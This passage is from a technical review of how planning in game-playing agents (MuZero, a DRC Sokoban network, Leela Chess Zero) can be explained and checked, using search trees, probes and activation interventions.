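Real search trees are much larger, and people may not be able to find anything useful in them. Lam, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, tested whether they could, using an agent for Tug of War, a strategy game they built on the StarCraft 2 engine. Each of the two players defends two bases, one per lane. Every 30 seconds, the players spend money on buildings that produce soldiers, who march down their lane and attack. A player wins by destroying an enemy base, or by having the healthier bases after 40 rounds.

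The agent searched two rounds ahead with a learned model. It considered 20 of its own actions and 10 of its opponent's at the root, then 5 and 3 at the next level, for up to 3,000 possible sequences. It chose the action with the best outcome against the opponent's strongest reply. Unlike MuZero's hidden states, its predicted states were readable descriptions of base health, buildings and troops.

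The interface showed a replay of the game and a graph of the estimated chance of winning for each of the 20 actions. A user could open the tree, which at first showed only the best line, and expand other lines to compare them. Three of the system's developers and two designers of the agent spent about four hours using it to review 13 games the agent had lost. They learned little from early moves, because nearly all actions had similar estimates. They had more success with moves just before sudden drops in the estimated chance of winning.

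They found several predictions that broke the rules of the game. In one, a damaged base regained health, which can't happen in Tug of War. In another, soldiers of one type appeared although the opponent had no building to produce them. In another tree, the agent had in effect lost a base, but the search continued past the end of the game and gave the impossible next state some chance of victory, which raised the rank of a losing line. They also wrote a script to check six lost games for rising base health, and found it at the decision point before the loss in four.

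This is good evidence that a readable tree can expose errors that can't be seen in the moves alone. It is weaker evidence that the errors made the agent lose those games, because testing that would require rerunning the search with the health corrected. The readers had built the system themselves, and there was no comparison group working without the tree. Lam and colleagues deliberately chose experts as the likely first users, and they warn that it can be hard to find anything useful in such trees without guidance.

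### Putting the tree into words

More recent systems try to summarise the search tree in sentences so that users don't have to read it. In *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025) fill sentence templates with search statistics. Their agent works in Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games, and needs no game-specific knowledge. The resulting sentences can state that a move leads to a proven win, or that the search chose a move for a reason other than its estimated chance of winning.

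One of their examples comes from Gomoku, a game in which players try to get five stones in a row. The explanation gives the chosen move a 54.91% chance of winning but adds that 95 other moves have a higher estimate. It attributes the choice to a different statistic, which averages the results of all simulations in which a move occurred at any later point. This is useful to a user, because it would have been false to say that the agent chose the move most likely to win. But the same explanation describes the position as balanced and 89 available moves as highly likely wins. This is probably because many of these estimates rest on a handful of simulations, and the template puts them into confident words without giving the counts. Kowalski and colleagues present their system as a proof of concept and did not test it on users.

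Another approach translates the user's question into formal logic and checks it against the search tree. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) does this for a transport-routing planner. Computation tree logic can describe branching futures, such as "every route from here keeps the vehicle within capacity". In a survey, 82 people preferred the resulting explanations to the alternatives, which is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

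In *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, An, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a later system that sorts questions about past decisions into 26 types, computes the answers from the tree, and uses a language model to write them up. They prepared 620 questions with reference answers and scored the explanations for factual consistency with an automatic measure called FactCC. The language model Llama 3.1 scored 25.8% alone and 67.9% with the logic system. Computing answers from the tree therefore helps a great deal, but FactCC compares one text with another, so it doesn't test whether the facts an explanation cites affected the decision.

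In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) drop the logic because experts would have to redesign it for every new task. Their language model reads the recorded tree directly. They tested it with 21 questions about FrozenLake, a small grid where the agent slips on ice and must avoid holes. In 15 cases, the explanation passed all their checks for key facts, such as the agent's action and the risk.

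A check for whether a fact is mentioned can miss a contradiction. In the sample explanation that Lu and colleagues print, the risk of moving down is 34.1% in one paragraph and 78.4% in another. The explanation gives the 34.1% risk as a reason for rejecting that move, even though it is lower than the 58.4% given for the chosen move. Lu and colleagues criticise the sample for its length and for omitting one of the available actions, but do not mention the conflicting figures.

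Their system also runs extra simulations when the saved tree has too little evidence to answer a question. This is a sensible way to find out what would have happened after another move. But the agent did not have those results when it acted, so an explanation should keep them separate from the original tree.

### When the search confirms the policy network

A search tree looks much the same whether the search found a new move or returned the policy network's first choice. In the second case, the explanation "it chose this after examining 50 futures" may be accurate and still overstate the search's effect on the decision.

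Hamrick and colleagues measured how much search at decision time adds to a trained MuZero's score. Across seven tasks, full MuZero scored 7.4 percentage points more than the same agents acting without search. Increasing search to 625 simulations per move lowered the median score to 4.7 points below that of the normal setting. The benefit of search varies with the agent and the task. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) covers agents trained on two control tasks, Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and on the Atari game Breakout. Throughout training, these agents did substantially better with search than with the policy network alone.

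Average scores also can't show what happened at a particular move. An agent might change its move in a third of positions without gaining any points, or change one move per game and win because of it. The only way to know is to compare the two choices in the position the explanation is about.

The prior also limits which futures the tree can contain. An untried action starts with a value of zero, so in a 50-simulation search, an action that the policy network rates at 0.01 has a selection score below 0.09 before its first visit. If another action's value stays above that, the search never tries the unlikely one. The unlikely action is then missing from the tree because of its low prior, and it would be wrong to explain its absence by saying that the agent foresaw a bad outcome.

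### Where the learned model goes wrong

The branches that an explanation cites as worse alternatives tend to be the ones MuZero predicts least accurately. He et al. took sequences of four to eight actions and compared the total reward MuZero's model predicted with the reward the real environment gave. The errors were larger for longer sequences and for sequences the agent was unlikely to choose. This makes sense, since MuZero learns its model from its own play, so its training data contain little about what happens after moves it rarely makes.

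He and colleagues then replaced the prior with equal probabilities, so that it no longer guided the search, and estimated values by simulating further play inside the model. In Lunar Lander and Breakout, this search failed completely, but it did much better with the normal prior. They conclude that the prior both saves time and keeps the search near moves for which the model is reliable.

Search can hurt performance even when the model is accurate. Hamrick and colleagues gave trained MuZero agents a perfect simulator but made them search breadth-first, trying every action at one level before going deeper, and performance collapsed. In Sokoban, where five simulations try every action once, choosing the action with the highest estimated value was substantially worse than following the policy network. This is probably because MuZero's value estimates are poor for positions its policy rarely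 reaches.

An explanation can therefore faithfully report MuZero's low estimate for the direct push even if the push would have worked, as with MuZero's outdated values on Mountain Car. A user who treats the search tree as a guide to the game, and not only to the agent, will then learn something false about the game.

Errors in the tree don't always produce bad moves, though. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) found in *Demystifying MuZero Planning* that averaging predicted values over many steps considerably reduced their error in Go, probably because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Larger searches kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but play in Breakout and Ms. Pacman got worse once the search reached thousands of simulations. A single predicted position may therefore be badly wrong even when the average that decides the move is about right, which is a reason not to base an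 explanation on one node deep in the tree.

A world model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to which of its errors matter. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, built world models for a grid in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. They added errors to relevant facts, such as the position of the key, or to irrelevant ones, such as a moving distractor. With two models whose total error differed by only 1%, the agent succeeded in 97% and 37% of attempts. Someone checking a tree explanation should therefore test the prediction it relies on, such as whether the corridor is blocked, rather than the model's average quality. Wang and colleagues knew which facts were relevant because they had designed the grid. When they tried to estimate relevance without that knowledge, they got a negative result.

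### Hidden states that nobody can read

In Tug of War, the developers could see that a base had regained health, but MuZero's hidden states can't be inspected that way. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) found that the states MuZero predicts for a series of actions can drift away from the states it computes from observations after taking those actions.

Guei and colleagues trained MuZero together with a decoder, a network that turns hidden states back into pictures of the game. For Go and Gomoku, the pictures were accurate a few steps ahead but blurry at 20 steps. For Atari games they were worse, especially for small moving objects. In Breakout, the ball was missing even from the decoded picture of the current screen. The agent still played Breakout quite well, which it could hardly have done without information about the ball, so the decoder was probably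 at fault. An object's absence from a decoded picture is therefore weak evidence that the agent failed to represent it. A clear picture of an object is better evidence that the agent represented it, but doesn't show that the agent used the object to estimate value.

The decoded Gomoku tree contained positions that can't occur. In one, a player had placed a stone on an occupied point. In another, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. These positions appear because MuZero rules out illegal moves only at the root and lets the search continue past the end of a game. Schrittwieser and colleagues rely on training to make these nodes harmless, and in the Gomoku tree White's impossible win did not reduce the value for Black. A user who saw that line might conclude that MuZero had missed Black's win, even though its estimate of the result was correct.

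The displayed line is also provisional. MuZero's next search may drop it, particularly if the line's later moves had only a few visits, so the explanation should describe it as the line MuZero favoured at that moment. A later section covers how well such lines predict MuZero's next moves.

### Running the search again

Because the search is a program, researchers can test the dependence claim directly. They first compare the action MuZero chose after searching with the action the policy network gave the highest prior. In the worked example these differ, so the search changed the move. If the two actions are the same, the search may still have mattered, because a bad enough forecast could have led MuZero to choose a different action.

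The next step is to change one forecast and repeat the whole search from the same position, with the same random seed and exploration noise switched off. Editing only the final visit counts would miss how a different value early on changes which moves later simulations explore. It also helps to run the unaltered search twice to check that the chosen move doesn't change anyway.

Which branch to change depends on the explanation. If the explanation is that MuZero avoided the direct push because its search predicted a sealed corridor, the test is to give the positions after that push the value they would have if the corridor were open. In the worked example, the direct push becomes the most-visited action once its value passes about 0.6. The explanation therefore passes if an open corridor would be worth 0.8. If it would be worth only 0.5, MuZero would still have pushed the box aside, so the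 explanation fails even though the tree contains the low value it cites.

Removing branches takes more care. Deleting the chosen action always forces a different move, and deleting the direct push leaves the choice unchanged, so we learn little from either. If the explanation is that MuZero pushed the box aside to reach the far box, a better test is to keep that first action and delete only the continuation into the corridor. If MuZero still pushes the box aside, it did not need that continuation to make its choice.

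A rerun can also reveal a reason that the explanation left out. Suppose the value of pushing the box aside drops from 0.70 to 0.35, while walking away is worth 0.40 and the direct push 0.30. Under the selection formula, the direct push gets about half of the 50 visits and is chosen, because the policy network favoured it from the start. Explaining that move by its forecast value would be wrong, since both alternatives had higher values.

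## Finding and altering a plan inside a network trained without a world model

Unlike MuZero, DRC has no search that anyone could log, so if it plans, the plan exists only as a pattern in its activations. Researchers have to find that pattern before they can check an explanation against it. Bush and colleagues did this for their Sokoban agent in four steps:

1. Choose concepts, here meaning facts about the future that a plan for this game would need to contain.
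2. Train probes to read those concepts from the network's activations.
3. Decode the concepts for the whole board while the network computes, and watch whether they form a plan and how it changes.
4. Alter the activations so that they represent a different plan, and see whether the agent follows it.

Probing tests an explanation's representation claim, watching the plan change gives some evidence about its evaluation claim, and altering the plan tests its dependence claim.

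### Choosing the concepts

Sokoban's rules are local, since what happens on a square depends on that square and its neighbours. Bush and colleagues therefore guessed that the agent would plan in terms of single squares, and they chose two concepts:

- The agent approach direction of a square is the direction from which the agent will next enter it.
- The box push direction of a square is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it.

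Each concept has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. "Never" means that the agent won't enter the square, or won't push a box off it, in the rest of the level. The correct values depend on what this agent does later, so the board alone doesn't determine them. Bush and colleagues let the agent finish each level and then labelled every earlier position with what had happened next, so the labels include the agent's mistakes.

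Drawing the two concepts on the board gives a map of arrows that shows the route a box will take, but not always which box the agent will move first. The probes for timed actions read all 2,048 activations in a layer and still did only slightly better than probes that read the board. Bush and colleagues concluded that the agent doesn't plan by writing out a sequence of actions. The decoded map can therefore support an explanation of where a box is going, but it gives much less support for an explanation of when the box will move.

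### Reading the concepts with probes

If **g** is the list of the 32 numbers that a layer of DRC holds for one square, a one-square probe computes a score for each possible value k,

l_k = **w**_k · **g**,

and predicts the value with the highest score. Here **w**_k is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns from examples, so the whole probe has only 160 weights. Bush and colleagues kept the probes this small so that they could do little computation of their own. They trained them on 3,000 episodes of play and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels.

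Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right. Bush and colleagues therefore scored the probes by macro F1. The F1 score for one value, such as "left", is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of the probe's "left" predictions that are correct and R is the share of true "left" squares that it labels "left". Macro F1 is the plain average of the five values' F1 scores, so rare values count as much as common ones.

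A high score alone wouldn't show that the network represents the future, because the probe might be predicting the next push from the layout of the board. To check for this, Bush and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation as a baseline. The macro F1 scores below are calculated from the scores they report for each value, using the best layer for each concept.

| Concept | Probe on one square's activations | Baseline on one square | Probe on a 3×3 patch of activations | Baseline on a 3×3 patch |
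|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent approach direction | 0.86 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Box push direction | 0.93 | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.52 |

The one-square baseline is easy to beat because its input shows only whether the square holds a wall, a box, a target or the player, while the activations for the same square can carry information from all over the board. The gap is still large in the fairer 3×3 comparison. Bush and colleagues also tried patches of up to 7×7 squares, most of the board, and again the larger patches helped the baseline far more than they helped the probes on activations. This suggests that the network stores each concept at the square it concerns.

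But even a baseline that saw the whole board would be limited, because a linear probe can't work out a route from raw squares. If the network had computed which side of each box the nearest reachable target was on, a probe might predict many pushes from the activations even though the network had represented no route. The probe results are strong evidence that the activations contain easily readable information about the agent's future, but weaker evidence that the network uses it as a plan.

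Hanna and Ameisen describe a case in which a successful probe of language models was probably misleading. They gave models the first sentence of a story and trained probes on the activations at the end of that sentence to predict which animal the model would mention in the next one. For two models, the probes reached an F1 near 0.6. They then replaced those activations, at every layer, with activations from a prompt that had led to a different animal. If the models had been planning the animal in advance, this should have made them write about the animal from the other prompt. After these tests, Hanna and Ameisen thought it unlikely that the models were planning.

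### Watching the plan form

When Bush and colleagues drew the decoded arrows on Sokoban boards, the arrows tended to join into paths from boxes to particular targets. They often showed a complete solution early in the level. Many of these drawings contained mistakes, mostly in the agent's route between pushes, but the mistakes nearly always disappeared in later steps.

To measure how the plan develops, Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 levels. This gave the network 15 extra ticks of computation, and they decoded the plan after each one. Macro F1 rose over the 15 ticks for both concepts in all three layers.

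Bush and colleagues describe this as the plan improving, but the labels come from what the agent later did, so a higher score means only that the decoded plan predicted the agent's behaviour more accurately. The score would rise in the same way if the agent gradually settled on a bad route. The result is good evidence that the network works towards its future actions over several ticks, but it doesn't show whether the network compares alternatives along the way.

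Bush and colleagues looked at how the arrows changed on levels they designed by hand. Routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets until they met, a pattern known as bidirectional search. Several routes could grow in a single tick, whereas standard search algorithms extend one position at a time.

Some routes also disappeared. In one level, the first decoded plan was to push a box down a corridor by the shortest route, which would have cut the agent off from another box and its target. Over the next few ticks, a longer route that avoided the corridor replaced it. In other levels, two boxes had routes to the same target until one switched to another target. When Bush and colleagues added a wall across a planned route in the middle of a level, the plan changed to go around it in all five examples they print. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, the plan changed in only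 three of five. They suggest that the agent may treat some routes as finished and stop searching for better ones.

These examples are consistent with an agent that evaluates its plans, but Bush and colleagues chose them as illustrations and call the evidence qualitative. They don't report how often the agent corrects a bad route. A simple rule that deletes arrows leading into a wall could also explain some of the examples.

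In a more systematic experiment, Bush and colleagues varied the corridor level from earlier in this report, in which pushing the near box straight onto its target seals off the far box. They built 80 levels for each of four corridor lengths (2, 6, 10 and 14 squares). The agent needed more thinking steps to solve at least half of the levels as the corridor got longer, from none at 2 squares to three at 14. The decoded plans suggest why. At first the plan was to push the near box straight onto its target. Meanwhile, a route for the agent grew backward from the far box, one square at a time, and the plan for the near box changed once this route reached the corridor's mouth.

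Using probes, Bush and colleagues found that the agent represented a route through the mouth of the corridor that conflicted with the direct push. They didn't probe for a representation of a future board with the corridor blocked. The evidence therefore supports "It pushed the box aside because it was going to need the entrance" better than "it foresaw that the entrance would be blocked", although a user might take the two to mean the same thing.

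Bush and colleagues also followed the agent through the first 50 million steps of its training. They trained new probes every million steps, because the concepts depend on how the agent behaves at that point. The agent began to benefit from extra thinking time in the same period that the probes became accurate. One would expect this if the agent uses the decoded plan, but many abilities improve early in training, so the timing could be a coincidence.

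### Altering the plan

An activation intervention is a more direct test. A probe's weights **w**_k point in the direction in activation space that the probe associates with the value k. Adding them to the activations of a square,

**g**′ = **g** + **w**_k,

should make the network represent that square as having the value k. If the agent acts on its plan, its behaviour should change to match.

Bush and colleagues designed two sets of 200 levels, making each set by rotating and reflecting 25 originals. In one set, the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route. In the other, it could push one box to a target by a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then marked the squares of the short route as "never" at every step. They also marked the first square of the long route with the direction that would lead the agent or the box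 along it, until the agent had made that move. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

They repeated everything with random vectors of similar size, since any large enough disturbance might stop the agent from taking the short route. The table gives average success rates over five trained and five random probes.

| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
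|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The figures for the random probes are surprisingly high and vary widely. For the agent's route in layer 3, the standard deviation over the five random probes was 37.9 percentage points, more than the average, so some random vectors must have worked quite often. The evidence that the plan's content matters is the difference between the trained and random rows. It is large for the agent's route in every layer and for the box's route in layer 3, but only about 25 points for the box's route in layer 1.

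Success also depended heavily on the "never" marks. When Bush and colleagues left them out and marked only the start of the long route, success fell much further for the agent's route than for the box's. The experiment therefore partly shows that the agent avoids squares marked "never". Still, the researchers marked only one square of the long route, and in the examples they print, the decoded plan afterwards contained the rest of it. The network had apparently formed a new plan to fit the change.

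Another set of interventions comes closer to testing an explanation. Bush and colleagues made 200 more corridor levels, none of which the agent could solve without extra thinking time. In some runs they changed only how the network represented the target square at the corridor's mouth, marking it as a square the agent would later step through, and left the near box's representation alone. In layer 2, this was highly successful at making the agent solve the levels, which required first moving the near box out of the way. Marking the near box to be pushed aside worked no better than random vectors in layer 2, but it worked well in layer 3. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between parts of its plan in layer 2, or between layers 2 and 3.

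Here a representation of a later step changed the agent's present push, which is the kind of link described in the explanation "because it was going to need the entrance." But the researchers had inserted that representation. To show that the agent depends on it in an ordinary game, they would have to take a game in which the agent pushes the box aside without intervention, remove the representation, and see whether the agent makes the direct push instead.

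### Reading the plan from single channels

A probe combines 32 numbers, and it may give weight to some that only correlate with the plan. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* avoids this by reading the plan without a probe. It studies the DRC network that Taufeeque and colleagues trained for their work on thinking time. This network has the same three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is a grid of activations with one number per square. The researchers inspected all 96 channels by eye and sorted them by what they seemed to represent.

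They found that 20 channels each represent box movements in one direction, and 10 represent the agent's own movements. A high activation at a square in a "box right" channel means a box on that square will go right. Another 29 channels combine several directions, which brings the total to the 59 path channels. The other 37 include channels for the immediate next action, channels that mark targets and other objects, and 21 that the researchers couldn't interpret.

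Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten steps, and long-term ones cover later steps. If two boxes will cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel holds the second push until the agent has made the first, and then the second push moves into a short-term channel. The channels therefore contain some of the information about order that Bush and colleagues' probes miss, because the probed concepts record only the next event on each square.

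To test the classification, the researchers erased what each chosen channel had carried over from its previous state and let the network recompute the channel from the remaining information. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate on medium-difficulty levels by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, the researchers also erased a random 37 path channels, which cut the solve rate by 41.3%. These results show that the network relies on the information the path channels carry over. But the test removes all of a channel's carried-over information at once, so it can't show that a particular forecast led to a particular move.

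The researchers also tried to make the agent take a chosen alternative action by editing the channels, using 10,000 steps of play.

| What they edited | Success at producing the chosen action |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action over the whole board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels | 86.3% |
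| Agent-movement channels | 53.2% |
| Box-movement probe | 82.5% |
| Agent-movement probe | 20.7% |

The highest scores, from editing the next-action channels, are the weakest evidence of planning. Those channels pass the chosen move to the output, so editing them is close to editing the decision itself. The 86.3% for box-movement channels is stronger evidence, because those channels also hold pushes the agent won't make until later. The agent-movement channels score lower partly because they affect the action only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't separate those cases.

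*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* argues from these scores that probes find a representation that predicts behaviour but doesn't fully control it. The difference is large for the agent's movements but small for boxes. The scores aren't comparable with the success rates of Bush and colleagues, because they required the agent to complete a whole route and solve the level, whereas here a single changed move was enough.

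### How the network extends and prunes routes

Because single channels hold the plan, the researchers could look for the weights that build it. DRC updates its grids with kernels, small arrays of weights that compute a square's new activation from the old activations around it. The kernels between path channels carry out something like a search:

1. Kernels that read the board activate path channels next to boxes and targets. These are the first pieces of a route.
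2. Forward kernels extend a route from a box, one square at a time, in the channel's direction. Backward kernels extend a route from a target in the same way, towards the box.
3. Turning kernels pass activation to a channel for another direction. Their weights are smaller, so a route usually turns only when it can't go straight.
4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activation, which stops the route.
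5. The forward and backward kernels also carry negative activation back along a blocked route. This weakens the route and lets another one take over.
6. Where routes in different directions compete for the same square, the channels suppress each other until the strongest wins.

The forward and backward kernels support Bush and colleagues' view that the network searches in both directions. They also encode how each move changes a position, which amounts to part of a world model even though nobody trained the network to have one.

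The researchers traced the pruning in a 20×20 level. A route growing backward from the target reached a fork and went straight, because the kernels for going straight are stronger. It then turned and ran into a wall. Negative activation spread back from the wall to the fork, the route weakened, and the other branch grew until it met the route from the box. When the researchers forced the activation at the wall to be positive, the network did not backtrack and planned a path through the wall.

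They repeated this on cases, drawn from 512 levels, in which part of a plan had faded sharply next to a square with negative activation. Forcing the activation at that square to be positive prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. The short-term figure may be lower because negative activation also has other uses in those channels, such as settling competition between directions. This is better evidence of evaluation than the examples of Bush and colleagues because it shows how the network rejects a route and gives a rate over many levels.

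The agent usually takes the shorter of two routes because the network's kernels finish building that route sooner, not because the network compares their lengths. The researchers tested this by starting the network with two partly built routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network chose the longer one, which arrived with stronger activation. When they left the longer route three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. An explanation that the agent chose a route for being shorter would therefore predict its choice on most boards but be wrong about how it made that choice.

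Knowing the mechanism also let the researchers fix a failure. The network can't solve one zigzag level once the board is larger than 15×15, because activation fades as the route gets longer. Multiplying the relevant kernels by 1.2 let the network solve the level on boards of up to 25×25.

The account still doesn't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Small changes that shouldn't matter, such as moving the agent by one square, sometimes change which plan the network follows. An explanation of why the agent chose one box before another would therefore go beyond what anyone has found in the network.

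### Other networks and another game

The researchers found similar path channels and extension kernels in four more DRC networks they trained from different random starting points, so the result isn't an accident of one training run. But DRC is unusually well suited to this kind of analysis because its memory has the same grid layout as the board.

Bush and colleagues applied their method to three other networks, with less training data for some of the probes. They call the results preliminary.

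| Network | What they found |
|---|---|
| DRC with one layer and nine ticks | It solved 84.9% of new levels. Probes beat the baselines, and interventions worked better for the agent's route than for the box's. |
| DRC with nine layers and one tick | It solved 94.2% of new levels. Only layers 8 and 9 clearly represented the agent's approach direction, and only layers 6 to 8 the box push direction. |
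| ResNet with 24 blocks and no memory | Probes for box pushes improved until about layer 10, and those for the agent's moves until about layer 16. |

The thinking-time test isn't useful for a network without memory, such as the ResNet, but the plans decoded from the ResNet suggest that such a network can refine a route from layer to layer within a single pass. However, only two of the four examples that Bush and colleagues print contain a successful plan by layer 10.

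In both the nine-layer DRC and the ResNet, interventions didn't always work best in the layer where probes were most accurate. In the nine-layer DRC, probes predicted box pushes slightly better from layer 8 than from layer 6, but interventions on the box's route were much more successful in layer 6. In the ResNet, interventions were very successful in the first layer, where probes were less accurate than in later layers. An explanation checked against only the layer with the most accurate probes might therefore be checked against a copy of the plan that has little effect on the action. For both networks, Bush and colleagues also had to multiply the probe vectors by four before the interventions worked.

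The other game was Mini PacMan, in which a DRC agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. In Sokoban, by contrast, nothing moves unless the agent moves it. Bush and colleagues report preliminary probing results for Mini PacMan and take them as evidence of planning. But Mini PacMan is also played on a grid, so these results don't show whether the method would work for a simulated robot, for example. There, researchers would probably have to probe a whole layer at once, and they couldn't draw the result as arrows on a board.

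They would also have to guess which concepts the agent plans with. For the Atari game Breakout, Bush and colleagues suggest probing for the bricks that the agent will remove with its next ten hits. If such a probe failed, the agent might still be planning with other concepts. The method is therefore much better at confirming a particular kind of plan than at showing that an agent has none.

### Whether AI agents find the same plan

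Researchers can depend less on their own guesses by having others study the network without knowing the answer. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, from October 2026, did this with AI research agents. Six agents, running on models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, shared a simulated research community called Station, where they could run experiments and read each other's papers. They received the Sokoban environment, a trained agent and the question of whether it forms internal plans. They had no web access and didn't receive Bush and colleagues' findings.

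The researchers had divided those findings into 11 statements: four about probing, four about how the plan forms and changes, and three about interventions. Over three runs, the agents recovered 8.33 of the 11 on average. An AI model graded the reports. A co-author of the original paper marked six of them without seeing the model's grades and agreed with it on 64 of 66 judgements. The agents did best on the probing statements. They generally chose concepts similar to those of Bush and colleagues, but had more trouble using them to steer the network. They didn't find the bidirectional search.

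This is some evidence that the two concepts are a natural choice for this network. It is not an independent replication, because Stephen Chung worked on both papers and the models may have been trained on the original, which appeared in 2025. But recall alone probably doesn't explain the result, since the same models recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the statements when working in two other research systems, often because they committed early to probing for unsuitable things.

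## Checking that a computed plan decides the action

When Bush and colleagues wrote a new route into a Sokoban network, the network usually followed it. That experiment doesn't show whether a plan the network forms by itself decides each of its moves. Researchers have found thousands of positions in which a chess network's plan doesn't decide its move. In these positions, they can read a winning move from the network's activations and show that information about a later move makes the winning move more likely, but the network plays a different one. An explanation that cited this look-ahead as the reason for the move the network played would be wrong.

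### Evidence of look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The studies below mostly examine the network alone. Given a position, it assigns a probability to every legal move in a single pass. It reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without a search program. The network learned to imitate the results of searches that an earlier version had run, so search during training could explain why its moves are good, as it could for a MuZero agent with its search switched off. The question is whether the network also looks ahead during the pass.

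Leela's network is a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models. It has 15 layers, numbered 0 to 14, and keeps a separate list of 768 numbers, called activations, for each of the board's 64 squares. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information between squares. Each head has 4,096 attention entries, one for each pair of squares. An entry sets how much one square receives from another. A move's final score depends only on the activations for the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on.

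Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, guessed from this design that the network would represent future moves on their own squares. They started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation. They discarded the puzzles that Leela got wrong and those that a weaker version of Leela could solve, because simple heuristics might be enough to solve the easier ones. About 22,500 remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates with a rook on h4. Jenner and colleagues count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

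They began with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that greatly affected Leela's output but hardly affected the weaker network's. Then they ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. They measured how far this lowered the log odds of the winning move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the move's probability.

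At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential other square in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the square where the first move lands, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

Jenner and colleagues next looked for how this information reaches the first move. In head L12H12, one attention entry carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. Setting that entry to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together. Other heads connect squares according to how a particular piece moves. When the researchers stopped information from leaving the third move's square through the heads for the piece making that move, the log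 odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the longer puzzles. In the rook example, this would keep the network from computing what a rook on h4 attacks.

Finally, they trained a probe that predicted the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so training put the information there. But the probe could still be working out the third move from facts about the present board, such as which pieces attack which squares, because the random network hasn't computed those facts either. The patching and attention results are harder to explain this way, and together the three experiments are strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in these puzzles.

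They don't show how often it does so in ordinary play. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent captured a sacrificed piece. Before the selection, the figure was 47%. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

### Representing a future move without searching for it

Jenner and colleagues followed a single line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether Leela compares lines. A network trained on search results might have learned the knight sacrifice and the rook mate as one pattern, with the start activating the rest. If so, we could correctly explain that Leela moved the knight because of the coming mate, but not that it had found this line better than the alternatives.

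Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the experiments to longer lines. Probes could also read the landing squares of the fifth and seventh moves, though accuracy fell with distance and was low for the seventh, but still above that of probes on a random network. Patching the fifth move's square affected the winning move in most types of puzzle. The effect was strongest when the opponent's replies landed on the squares the player had just moved to, and very weak when the fifth move landed on the same square as the fourth, which was the opponent's.

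L12H12 also mattered much more in some puzzles than in others. It was the most important head when the opponent's reply landed on the first move's square and the third move landed elsewhere. When the reply went to a different square, patching any single head had little effect. If disabling L12H12 in such a position doesn't change the move, the plan may still affect the move through a different connection.

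Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with an alternative line of play. Altering the squares involved in one line often made Leela choose the other, which Cruz takes as evidence that the network considers several lines. The result suggests that both lines were in contention, but a network that scores first moves using only learned patterns in the current position could also switch, because altering the board can lower one move's score below the other's. A more specific test of comparison would leave the board unchanged, alter only the network's representation of one line's outcome, and check whether the preferred first move changes.

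### Solutions that the last layers drop

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined how Leela's preferred move changes from layer to layer. The network updates its activations h in steps of the form

h_new = Norm(αh + F(h)),

where F(h) is what the step adds, α is a constant of about 2.34, and Norm rescales the result. To read out the preference at a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues set F(h) to zero in every later layer and passed the result to the part of the network that scores moves. This gives the move the network would choose if the later layers added nothing.

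The network never plays from a middle layer, so a readout could be misleading. But readouts from later layers produce better chess. In a tournament between them, the version stopped after layer 0 had an Elo rating of 614, compared with 1,361 after layer 12, 1,731 after layer 13, and 2,264 for the full network. On average, the last layer improves the moves a great deal.

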